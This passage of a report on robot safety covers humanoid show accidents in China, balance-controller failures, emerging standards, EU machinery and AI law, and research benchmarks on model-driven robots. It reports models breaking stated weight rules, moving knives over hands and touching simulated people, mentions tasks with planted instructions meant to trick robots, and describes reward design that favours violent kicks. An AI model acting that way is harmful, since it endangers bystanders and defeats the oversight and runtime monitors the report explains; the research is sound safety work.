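The family and the museum therefore agree that a person was in control, which nobody has established for most of the other accidents. The mother says the class came to watch a robot show, while the museum says the robot was still in rehearsal. Rehearsal is a poor excuse, since an operator who is still practising needs to keep the robot farther from five-year-olds. The mother also says there was no barrier or warning line, and that nobody gave the family the operator's training records or the robot's logs. The parties settled in August 2026 without publishing the terms, and the museum's robot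 shows continued, according to Yangcheng Evening News (2026).

### Accidents known mainly from video

On 1 June 2026 a robot doing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in Urumqi, in Xinjiang, kicked a boy in the abdomen. He was not seriously hurt. His mother posted a video, and his parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1, Unitree's smaller humanoid, but gives no established cause. Someone may have triggered the kick by remote control, or it may have been one step in a stored routine. China Newsweek reports that many children were watching from close by, with no solid barrier.

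A robot swung an outstretched arm into a boy's face during a dance in Shaanxi province on 21 March 2026. NDTV's *Dancing robot slaps child in face at public show in China* tentatively identifies the robot as a G1 and reports that its programmed routine continued while handlers pulled it away. Liberty Times (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that the robot danced for more than ten seconds after the blow before staff shut it down. Infobae appears to describe the same accident but gives no date, so readers could easily mistake it for a separate one.

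Liberty Times suggests that the robot lost precise control of its arm. But the robot carried on dancing, so it is at least as likely that the arm moved exactly as programmed and the boy was within reach. NDTV describes a cordoned-off area, while World Journal (2026) says there was no safety barrier around the stage. Both could be right if the cordon was only tape or rope, which an arm can swing across.

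The same month, a humanoid robot's leg hit a boy during a martial-arts sequence at a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong province. Yicai reports that four humanoids were performing on a stage and that children climbed over a cordon to touch them, although staff had repeatedly told people to keep back. The rental company said that once the robot had received the command, it could not promptly stop performing.

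### Little autonomy and no check for people

These robots had very little autonomy in the usual sense. In Xiangyang, a person steered the robot and, by the museum's account, made the mistake. In a choreographed show, a programmer chooses the movements in advance and someone starts them with a remote control. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the decision to kick is at or near step 1, where the person does everything.

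An even clearer case is a video from December 2025 in which a man wore a motion-capture suit that recorded his movements, and a Unitree robot copied them. According to Mugglehead's *Martial arts tech fail*, the robot lagged behind him, and its foot hit him in the groin. Every movement came from the man, who was standing somewhere else by the time the robot repeated his kick. The source is a minor outlet describing a viral clip, but the mechanism is simple.

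Rating automation separately for each of the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens describes such robots better than a single level of automation does. A dancing humanoid balances almost fully automatically, measuring its posture and adjusting its joints many times a second, but it relies entirely on people to detect the audience. If the operator doesn't notice a child within reach, nothing else will stop a kick that could hit the child.

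A stored routine also weakens the operator's control, because the operator approves every movement in it with one press of a button. If the routine lasts ten seconds and the operator can't interrupt it, a child running at 3 metres per second could start almost 30 metres away and still reach the robot before it finishes. Checking the floor before pressing the button is not enough. The organiser also needs a barrier that children can't cross, or a robot that can safely break off the routine.

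The same calculation shows how far away the barrier should be. Suppose a robot 1.3 metres tall drifts two steps of 0.3 metres towards the audience and kicks with a leg 0.7 metres long. Its foot reaches 1.3 metres from where it started. If it falls forwards instead of kicking, its head lands about 1.9 metres from the starting point, and an outstretched arm could reach further. A barrier 1.5 metres from the starting point would keep the audience out of reach of the kick but not the fall.

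### How a tether can upset a balance controller

The most widely shared video of a humanoid out of control circulated in early May 2025. It shows an H1, Unitree's larger model, hanging from a small crane by a cable attached to its head. The robot suddenly flails its arms and legs while two men stand beside it; no audience is visible. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* gives its weight as 47 kilograms and its joint torque as up to 360 newton-metres. At the end of a half-metre limb, that torque produces a force of 720 newtons, about the weight of 73 kilograms, though the strongest joints are probably in the legs.

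The usual explanation is that the safety tether disturbed the balance controller, the program that keeps the robot upright. On an open floor, this program works in a loop:

1. Sensors in the body measure how far the robot is leaning and how fast the lean is changing.
2. The controller compares this with the posture it is supposed to hold.
3. It commands the joints to push the feet against the floor, take a step or swing the arms.
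4. The floor pushes back, the body straightens, and the next measurement shows a smaller lean.

A cable pulling on the robot's head can prevent the balance controller from correcting a lean. The controller has no measurement of the cable's tension, so it responds as it would to the start of a fall, by pushing the feet against the floor. But the cable still holds the head to one side or jerks it back the other way. If the cable is carrying part of the robot's weight, the feet also grip the floor less well. The next measurement shows a lean as large as before or larger, so the controller commands a stronger correction. Swinging the arms makes this worse, because the body twists in the opposite direction and the sensors register that too.

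Engineers describe such a loop by its gain, the size of each error divided by the size of the previous one. If the gain were 0.5, for example, a lean of 5 degrees would shrink to 2.5 degrees, then 1.25, and soon disappear. If the gain were 1.5, the lean would grow to 7.5 degrees, then about 11, and reach 57 degrees after six corrections. In practice, the motors reach their limits first, and the robot thrashes at full strength. If each correction took a quarter of a second, all six would take 1.5 seconds, less than the two seconds a supervisor might need to notice and react.

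This account is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it for this video. New Atlas traces it to a YouTube channel, mentions a program that ran incorrectly as another possibility, and had received no answer from Unitree. The setting is also uncertain. The channel placed the scene at a public event, but Ngo's *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (2025) places it in a factory. Boing Boing's *Humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025) reports that the robot stopped once a worker pulled the crane back and the robot hung in the air. Lifting it may have ended the disturbance, but Infobae, describing what appears to be the same footage, says the men disconnected the robot.

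A second video, from July 2025, is better evidence of the general problem because the person responsible explained what happened. A suspended H1 belonging to REK, a robot-fighting company, thrashed until its crane fell over. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, reports that it narrowly missed the technicians and that nobody had independently verified the clip. REK's Cix Liv wrote that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", according to Dynamic Business. The policy, a trained control program, was apparently meant for a robot standing on a floor, so pushing with its feet had no effect and the error never shrank.

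According to Popular Science, Liv blamed human error. He did start the wrong program, but a simple check could have kept it from running until sensors showed weight on both feet. A runtime monitor could also have cut the power if several corrections in a row had failed to reduce the lean. Cutting the power would have been safe in either video because the crane was there to hold the robot up. Unitree tells developers in a manual that starting a robot while it is suspended is for debugging and advises them to use the company's own support bracket to avoid accidents.

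### The fall and the attempt to stand up

A robot performing without a crane has nothing to catch it if it falls. Early in 2026, a G1 lost its balance and fell in front of a crowd in China, then thrashed its limbs, hitting a man in the nose. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* reports that he appeared to be the robot's operator and had tried to catch it. The thrashing was almost certainly automatic, whatever he had been controlling before the fall.

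Eren Chen, who shared the footage, blamed the way Unitree trains the robot to stand up. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a control program tries out movements, usually in simulation, and a score called the reward determines which ones it keeps. If the reward depends only on getting upright quickly, a violent kick that helps the robot up scores at least as well as a gentle push. The program also won't learn to avoid bystanders unless the designers include them in training and penalise hitting them.

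Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, which also makes humanoids, so he has an interest in criticising a competitor. Futurism found some support for his explanation in other videos, in which fallen G1s often but not always thrash. Viewers can't tell from the clip whether this robot was trying to stand up or still trying to break its fall. If Chen is right, standing up is a fallback action that is safe only if the floor is empty, much as the Cruise car's pull-over was safe only if the road was empty.

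A simple remedy in that case would be for the robot to relax its joints once it is lying on the floor, where it can't fall any further, and wait until an operator has checked the surroundings and pressed a button. The show would stop for perhaps half a minute. The remedy would not help someone who tries to catch the robot as it falls, which handlers will be tempted to do as long as the machines are expensive.

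### Why cutting the power is not a safe state

An emergency stop on most machines removes the power from the motors. For a linen cart this is nearly ideal, but a standing humanoid needs its motors in order to stand, so it collapses. The energy released is the robot's weight multiplied by the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 35-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, that is

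35 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 206 joules

The loaded linen cart had 150 joules at one metre per second. A person under the robot would absorb only part of the 206 joules, because the floor and the robot's joints take some of the energy. But the upper body falls fastest. If the robot topples like a rigid pole with its feet in place, its head reaches the floor at about 6 metres per second. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about a second, which leaves a small child little time to get out of the way.

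The energy of the fall comes from gravity, so weaker motors would not reduce it. A lighter or shorter robot would fall with less energy, and so would one that crouched first. If the robot squats until its centre of mass has only 0.2 metres left to drop, cutting the power releases 69 joules, a third as much as from standing. Squatting requires power and a working controller, so it doesn't help when the battery connection or the controller has failed. Joints that resist movement when unpowered would slow the collapse in those cases.

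Freezing mid-kick is no better, because the robot is standing on one foot and needs the rest of the movement to recover its balance. This may be why the robot in Linyi could not break off its routine, although the rental company gave no technical reason. A choreographer could divide the routine into short sections that each end with both feet on the floor, and have the robot start the next section only while the operator holds down a button. If the longest section lasts one second, releasing the button stops the robot within a second and leaves it standing.

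### Standards for robots that balance

Factory standards were written for machines that stay upright when switched off. An ISO working group is now writing ISO 25785-1 for "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots, which need continuous control to keep their balance. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry could not agree on what counts as a humanoid, since designs differ in their number of limbs and some have wheels. The group therefore defined its scope by whether a robot stays upright when its power fails. This scope includes two-legged, four-legged and other balancing robots, and makes falling one of the main hazards.

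ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They aim to publish the standard around May 2028, which Franklin calls fast for a standard. Its scope is industrial, so it may not cover a show in a shopping centre. Franklin says humanoids are on the border between the existing standards for industrial and service robots.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots will take effect sooner, on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth covers a simulation platform for testing. The Beijing humanoid robot centre led the drafting of the part on motion control. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with the centre's head of standards, E Lei, gives a suggested maximum of 0.5 metres per second for a robot approaching people, about half the speed of a stroll.

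A 35-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 metres per second has 4.4 joules of kinetic energy. If it falls over, gravity adds about 47 times as much, so a limit on walking speed barely reduces the energy of a fall. It also doesn't slow a kick, because the foot can move quickly while the body stays in one place. A limit would help against a robot that walks into people. In Chengdu in February 2026, for example, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator. But a limit would probably not have prevented the injuries in Xiangyang, Urumqi or Shaanxi.

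Most of the other figures that E describes concern what the robot can do. It must walk steadily at 1 metre per second or faster on flat ground and grasp rigid objects at least 90% of the time. Some of the requirements should indirectly make falls less common. The robot must update its measurements of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. But a robot that meets both of these requirements could still kick a child, because neither covers the people around it.

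*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, including collision avoidance and ways to handle falls, and that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

### Manufacturers, organisers and design limits

Unitree has said little about what it might change. It did not answer New Atlas about the H1. It also did not reply to Global Times for *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026), after its new H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed flip at an event in Hangzhou in October 2026. When asked whether it had modified the robot in Xiangyang, Anda said only that it provided operating services. Boston Dynamics has been more open about falls, writing that they happen more often and more visibly now that 1,100 of its four-legged Spot robots are in use, but that remark does not describe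 a design measure.

Chinese law may give manufacturers little reason to act. Luo Sikai, a lawyer whom Yicai interviewed, said that the operating company and the venue are liable for such accidents, and that the manufacturer is liable only if someone proves a defect in the robot. A defect is hard to prove because no independent body routinely investigates these accidents the way police investigate traffic accidents. The family in Xiangyang could not obtain the operating logs.

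Safety therefore depends mostly on operators, who need no licence. A former rental worker told Yicai that some people learn to run a common model in an hour or two. The manager of one amusement park told China Newsweek that his shows always have an operator and a safety officer, who clear the crowd before any large movement. He said these precautions are voluntary.

Zhou Di, an engineer on a panel of experts for China's science ministry, told Yicai that the robots can't be relied on to avoid obstacles in a crowd, because children run about suddenly and people block the sensors. He said that many shows leave the robot's torque and range of movement unrestricted for spectacle, although it is technically possible to limit them. He wants both limits to be compulsory, with solid barriers for kicks and arm swings and an emergency stop within the operator's reach. For a balancing robot, that stop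 should trigger a controlled squat if the controller still works.

An official pilot scheme in Beijing requires commercial robot shows to have safety officers and an electronic fence that keeps the robot inside its performance area. The fence should help when a robot wanders off its path, as in Chengdu. To contain kicks and falls as well, the fence would have to be far enough inside the physical barrier to allow for the robot's full reach. Even then, it would not protect a child who climbs over the barrier, as in Linyi.

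## Tests of whether general-purpose models make robots safer

A robot that recognised a child climbing over the barrier could stop its routine. None of the show robots described above is known to have had that ability, so narrowness itself may have caused the harm. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how safely robots behave when they run on the kind of model that powers chatbots.

A general-purpose model learns from huge amounts of text and images instead of examples of one task. A vision-language model answers in words when asked about a picture. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers often combine the two. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model plans the steps and talks to people while another moves the robot.

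### What general reasoning could add

The main argument for general-purpose models is that nobody has to list every hazard in advance. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, give the examples of handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. They call avoiding such hazards semantic safety, because it depends on what things are and how people use them, and they consider it infeasible to write down all the rules. A vision-language model has probably already learned about both hazards. It might also have recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, which Uber's software never did.

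With a camera, the linen cart could use such a model to detect a patient on the floor, even if its designers had never considered that situation. But a model can't make up for a missing sensor. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that serves spoiled milk because it has no sense of smell.

Narrowness also protects people. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why home robots have been fairly safe: their motors were slow and weak, engineers programmed their movements, and their tasks were simple and involved few tools. General-purpose models change the last two, and a kitchen robot, unlike the linen cart, can hand someone a knife.

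Some of the earlier accidents happened even though a person capable of general reasoning was operating or supervising the robot. The operator in Xiangyang knew what a five-year-old was and still steered the robot towards her. Rafaela Vasquez would have recognised Herzberg at once if she had been watching the road. A model doesn't get bored or distracted, so it might do better than they did, but only if the robot's motors responded to its decisions in time.

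### Recognising a hazard

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's judgement separately from a robot's movement. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, uses injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. In one of the 319 written scenarios, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury from four options, rates its severity and predicts how a proposed action would affect the risk. Five people labelled each scenario to establish the right answers.

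The largest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered in September 2025 identified the injury correctly in 92.3% of cases on average. The top models scored only 74% on judging the effect of an action, which a robot needs to do before it moves.

The models were worse at recognising risks in videos than in text. The benchmark includes 287 artificial videos, each five to ten seconds long, in which a safe situation turns dangerous. Accuracy was 27% lower on the videos than on text for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for OpenAI's GPT-5. Accuracy fell less for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have been helped by the fact that Google's own software generated the videos.

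The models also had trouble respecting a robot's physical limits. Jindal and colleagues gave them a rule, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. Across 164 pictures, the models broke the rule between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Training one model on 200 more examples lowered its rate below every other model's, so the weakness is partly due to training. But a narrow robot can enforce the same rule with a load sensor that stops the lift, without having to estimate weight from a picture.

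### Acting within a fraction of a second

For each video, the models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this best, with an average error of 0.75 seconds, and came within half a second in 56% of the videos. A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 75 centimetres in 0.75 seconds. The error excludes the time the model took to produce its answer.

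Google has since released a model for robots that it says is faster and safer. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. It also reports an average error of 0.96 seconds in finding key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. This error comes from a different test, so it is not comparable with the earlier one.

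Google DeepMind doesn't present its models' ability to stop for people as a substitute for a protective stop. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says this ability "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company's official description of that model, tells users not to rely on the model for work in which a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

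Two later studies measured how long the models take. In *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026), a small vision-language model took 0.24 seconds on average to check whether a person was close to a real robot arm, while a large model took 4.3 seconds to decide what to do next. In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds to review one proposed action.

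The table gives the protective separation distance for each of these delays, using the earlier example of a person walking towards a moving arm. The person and the arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so every extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the distance.

| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional safety sensor | 0.1 seconds | 1.2 metres |
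| Check by a small model | 0.24 seconds | 1.6 metres |
| Decision by a large model | 4.3 seconds | 12.1 metres |
| Review by a general-purpose model | 20 seconds | 52.9 metres |

If the person appears just after a check has begun, the arm has to wait for the next one, and the small model's distance grows to about 2.2 metres. The large model is far too slow to trigger the stop in an ordinary room, but it can be used once the arm has stopped, as long as staying still is safe. After the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, for example, spending four seconds checking the camera images before moving off would have had almost no downside.

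### A robot and a person in the same kitchen

Chen and colleagues built a system in which a large model writes a short program, called a tripwire, before each movement. The tripwire checks for particular changes while the robot moves. It uses a small model to detect people and halts the robot if, for example, someone comes within 0.3 metres. The large model then decides whether to wait, back away or continue, and writes a new tripwire.

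The tests used 168 simulated kitchen scenes. A simulated person mopped the floor in the robot's path, moved a plate it needed, closed the fridge or chopped food beside the robot. Any contact counted as a failure. This is stricter than the ISO force limits, so the results can't be read as injury rates.

The best of the four action models tested, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, touched the person in 86 scenes when it worked alone. Adding a large model that could intervene only between movements reduced the number to 66, and adding tripwires reduced it to 32. The last two versions used the same large model, so the drop from 66 to 32 came from interrupting the robot sooner, not from a better understanding of kitchens.

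A fixed rule was even safer. When the robot held still whenever the person was within 0.6 metres, it avoided contact in 86.0% of the scenes used for this comparison, against 81.3% with tripwires that the large model kept rewriting. However, it finished only 16.1% of its tasks, against 38.7% with the tripwires. The general reasoning therefore mainly helped the robot finish more tasks, but made it slightly less safe than the fixed rule did. That tradeoff may still be worthwhile, because an owner might well switch off a rule that lets the robot finish so few tasks.

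A more capable model did not make the robot safer. When OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-6.1 Sol as the large model, the share of scenes without contact fell from 81.3% to 73.8%. In a smaller test of 40 scenes, the robot touched the person in 17 with Claude Opus 5.5 and in nine with GPT-6.1 Sol, but Claude ran at a lower reasoning setting and wrote about half as many tripwires.

The simulation also paused while the models were computing, which favours slow models. In trials with a real arm, which ran without pauses, the arm had to hang up a mug or a towel while a researcher blocked its path or moved the object. It succeeded without touching anyone in 25 of 40 trials with tripwires, in five with the large model intervening between movements, and in one with the action model alone.

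### Harm without a collision

A robot can do something dangerous on a path that a collision detector would not flag, as two models did in tests by Zhu and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk to the correct basket but took it directly over a power strip. Google's Gemini 4 Argon kept moving a knife above a hand that had reached into the target basket.

The RoboRisk benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real arm, and people judged the outcome of every run. Harm included near misses and damage to objects such as phones. Some tasks contain planted instructions meant to trick the robot, but these fooled neither GPT-6 Astra nor Gemini 4 Argon. With those tasks excluded, GPT-6 Astra still caused harm in roughly 13% of simulated runs and Gemini 4 Argon in roughly 10%, and they were the best of the four models tested in simulation.

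A model can contain a great deal of information about knives and still move one badly. The smaller GPT-6 Luna knocked over objects and collided with people in the simulation. It moved the real arm so unpredictably in early trials that the researchers left it out of the physical tests.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the models a list of safety rules and added a faster model that scored each task and action before the robot carried it out. With these changes, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs. The average run time for the two OpenAI models they timed rose from 245 to 249 seconds. On the real arm, four models caused no harm in 13 runs each, but that is too few runs to rule out a true harm rate of up to about 20% for any one model.

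The system runs these checks mostly before a movement starts. During a long movement, it checks again only before the gripper opens or the robot pours something. If a child reaches across the table halfway through, a faster safeguard is still needed to stop the robot.

With the real arm, none of the four models managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife, and in many trials they never began the task. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Declining is safe, but the difference means that a model's behaviour around simulated people does not reliably predict its behaviour around real people.

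### Safeguards as broad as the robot's tasks

Sinha and colleagues argue that automatic safeguards for a general-purpose robot may themselves have to be "safety generalists". A conventional safeguard keeps the robot out of a set of forbidden physical states, such as moving at full speed within 1.2 metres of a person. This works when the same states are always dangerous, but a robot that does many jobs will meet situations where the danger depends on context. For example, switching off a building's electricity is safe during planned maintenance but may be disastrous at other times. A safeguard that checks only positions and speeds cannot distinguish these cases, because the robot moves its arm the same way in both.

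Even simple limits can require some of this understanding. Huang and colleagues derived three limits from ISO/TS 15066: a minimum distance from people, a maximum speed and a list of things the robot must not touch. A short program, such as a runtime monitor, can check all three. But the distance limit applies when the robot is holding a dangerous tool, so applying it requires recognising the tool.

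A broad safeguard may be as hard to verify as the robot it supervises. It may also make the same mistakes as the robot if both use the same cameras and similar models.

A narrow robot is much easier to check than a general-purpose one. Suppose the linen cart carries one kind of load to ten places and can make three kinds of movement, which gives 30 combinations. Testing each one ten times would take about 20 hours, at the 245 seconds per run in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A home robot that handles 200 objects in 50 places with 20 kinds of action has 200,000 combinations. Testing each of those ten times would take more than 15 years, and a software update could make the results out of date. Simulation is faster, and many of the combinations are harmless, but someone has to identify the harmless ones.

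Force limits remain useful for a general-purpose robot because they work regardless of the model's output, but they are harder to set because they must allow for the robot's most demanding task. For the chess robot, a safe cap of 5 newtons was still ten times what it needed to hold a piece. With the same friction, a two-kilogram pan requires about 20 newtons. A tenfold margin would raise the cap to 200 newtons, above the limit of 140 for sustained pressure on an adult's hand. A designer could accept a smaller margin or let the model raise the cap whenever the robot picks up a pan, but the second option keeps a person's finger safe only if the model can distinguish it from a pan handle.

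## The European duty to keep a machine within its task and movement space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Under it, manufacturers set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could lead to danger. A designer who lets a model raise a robot's force limit will therefore have to show that this cannot endanger anyone.

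The Regulation covers machines from chainsaws to factory robots, but it excludes motor vehicles that have their own EU approval rules, so robotaxis fall outside it. It also excludes most household appliances, probably including robot vacuum cleaners. Delivery robots are a borderline case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), as first published, opens with recitals, which explain the law's purpose but impose no duties. One recital extends the Regulation to road vehicles that no other EU law covers, except for risks from driving on public roads. The Regulation would therefore probably cover risks from a delivery robot's lid and battery, but perhaps not from its decision to cross on a red light.

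Dealers may keep selling individual machines that reached the EU market under the old rules before the changeover, so older robots will remain in use for years.

### Machines that learn

A safety requirement in the Regulation's third annex forbids a control system from making a machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". For the linen cart, the task might be carrying sheets from the laundry to ten wards, and the movement space might be the service corridors and lifts. The manufacturer defines both, so the duty would have little effect if the definitions were very broad.

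Where software performs a safety function, the same machines must also be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year. Someone must also be able to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. The wording could mean a person standing beside the machine or an engineer sending a software update, so it doesn't clearly require a human in the loop, or even on the loop.

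The records serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. In Xiangyang, a family could not get the logs of the robot that kicked their daughter. This clause would give a family in that position no right to them.

All three duties apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. They do not cover a robot whose program never learns, however much it does without a person. This excludes many narrow robots, including any chess arm or storage cart that only carries out a written sequence.

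The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that learned during development and no longer changes. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the network's behaviour came from learning and is hard to predict. That reading would cover most machine learning used for safety in machinery. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would benefit commercially from this reading.

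There are good arguments both for and against treating a frozen network as self-evolving. The European Union law requires manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests change after the sale. But a recital contrasts self-evolving systems with software that cannot learn and that programmers wrote only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but programmers didn't write its behaviour in that way either. From a safety engineer's point of view, Intertek's reading, which includes frozen networks, makes more sense, because a frozen network can fail to recognise a person just as a learning one can.

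If self-evolving software that uses machine learning performs a safety function, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) must examine it. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limits this examination to the embedded learning system. For a cart with a learned person detector, the notified body would examine the detector, while the manufacturer could usually assess the brakes itself. This is a weak point because a cart that detects a person can still hit them if it takes too long to stop.

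### What a fixed program must still do

One recital exempts non-learning software from the rules on outside assessment. The rest of the Regulation still applies to this software, including many requirements for every machine. For example, faults and errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and an emergency stop may back up other safeguards but not replace them.

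Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". An example is a child recapturing too early in a game against a chess robot. The robot's manufacturer could not rely on telling players to wait, because the Regulation puts safe design and protective measures ahead of warnings, as ISO's standards do.

The rules for autonomous mobile machinery also apply to machines that run a fixed program and do not learn. A mobile machine is covered if it can perform all its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's constant involvement, so the linen cart probably is.

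Such a machine must work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or carry devices that detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk. Some machines need both. A hospital can't fence off its corridors, so the cart has to detect people. A scanner that misses the fallen patient's arm would probably not meet this requirement. The detection rule therefore protects the patient better than the movement space rule, because the cart can run over the arm without leaving its corridor or its task.

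| Requirement | Machines | Does it apply to a fixed program? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Self-evolving machines with varying autonomy | No |
| Record safety-related decisions for one year | The same machines, if software performs safety functions | No |
| Allow correction at all times | The same machines | No |
| Enclosed zone or detection of people | Autonomous mobile machinery | Yes |
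| Supervisory function | Autonomous mobile machinery, "where relevant" | Yes |
| No hazards from errors in control logic | All machinery | Yes |

### The supervisor's limited role

The supervisory function in the table lets a person remotely receive information from an autonomous mobile machine and give it a few orders. The European Union defines it as surveillance that is not permanent, so a dispatcher doesn't have to watch every cart all day. Another clause directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which fits the experiments on how quickly attention fades.

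The dispatcher may use this function to stop a cart, start it, or bring it to a safe position and state. She may do so only while she can see the cart's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and while its protective devices are working. The cart must also perform its safety functions by itself when it receives an order, so pressing "start" must not override its detection of a person in front of it.

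The machine has to alert its human supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need her intervention. It can't alert her to mistakes it doesn't detect, such as misreading a traffic light.

The machine must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. If the hospital's wireless network failed, all its carts would have to stop, perhaps with one across the lift doors. But under another clause, losing a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. To satisfy both clauses, the designer could have each cart check its connection before entering a doorway or lift, though the connection could still fail while the cart is partway through.

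### Article 14 and the Omnibus

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output. The system must also have a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

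Article 14 mainly concerns what the supervisor can understand and do, while the movement-space duty limits the machine whether or not anyone is supervising it. Limiting the machine is far more useful when a robot can injure someone within a second. Article 14 is better suited to slow decisions, such as whether to send the cart into a ward during an evacuation.

The EU AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set later dates for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

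The Omnibus delayed the rules for machinery and also changed which ones apply. Previously, AI that served as a safety component in a machine could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Cooley explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex, so most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply to it directly. Article 14 is one of those provisions. The European Commission must instead add relevant health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation's third annex, in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

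For about a year and a half after January 2027, human oversight of robots will depend mainly on the Machinery Regulation's clauses. It is not yet clear how much of Article 14 the Commission will carry over.

### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

The Regulation leaves manufacturers to work out how to keep a machine within its limits. One well-established method, the Simplex architecture, combines a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify with a runtime monitor and a simple, verified fallback. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software safely while a system was running.

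Suppose the linen cart uses a learned planner to choose its speed and direction. Many times a second, the monitor calculates where the cart would stop if it carried out the planner's next command and then braked. If the cart would stop inside its permitted space, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the monitor takes control from the planner and applies the brakes.

The monitor has to intervene before the machine reaches the boundary, because by then it is too late to prevent a violation. A cart that moves at 1 metre per second and needs half a metre to brake must start braking at least half a metre from the boundary. If the monitor and the brakes together take 0.2 seconds to respond, the cart covers another 0.2 metres, so the monitor has to intervene at least 0.7 metres from the boundary.

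This design lets the manufacturer make the planner as complicated as it likes, because engineers only have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch between the two controllers. They can replace the planner without repeating all that work, as long as the new one doesn't change the cart's weight, top speed or brakes.

But the fallback has to be safe in every situation where the monitor might trigger it. Braking works for a cart on a level floor, but it may not hold a loaded cart on a wet ramp. Cutting the power would make a humanoid collapse, and pulling over was the wrong response for the Cruise car. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback in bad conditions, as well as the monitor's decision to use it.

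*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines. A drone can't safely switch off in mid-air, so its fallback is to fly back along its own path and land. The researchers analysed ways this could go wrong, including a collision that starts a fire or an explosion, and combined laboratory experiments with a simulated mine with obstacles such as people.

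The designer also has to decide when the planner regains control. Under the Regulation, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stoppage only if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A sensible rule for the cart would be to wait until the path has been clear for several seconds or, after a collision, until someone has checked.

### Geofences

The most direct way to enforce a movement space is a geofence, a boundary on a map that a robot's software must not let it cross. A monitor compares the robot's position with the boundary and brakes the robot in time to keep it inside.

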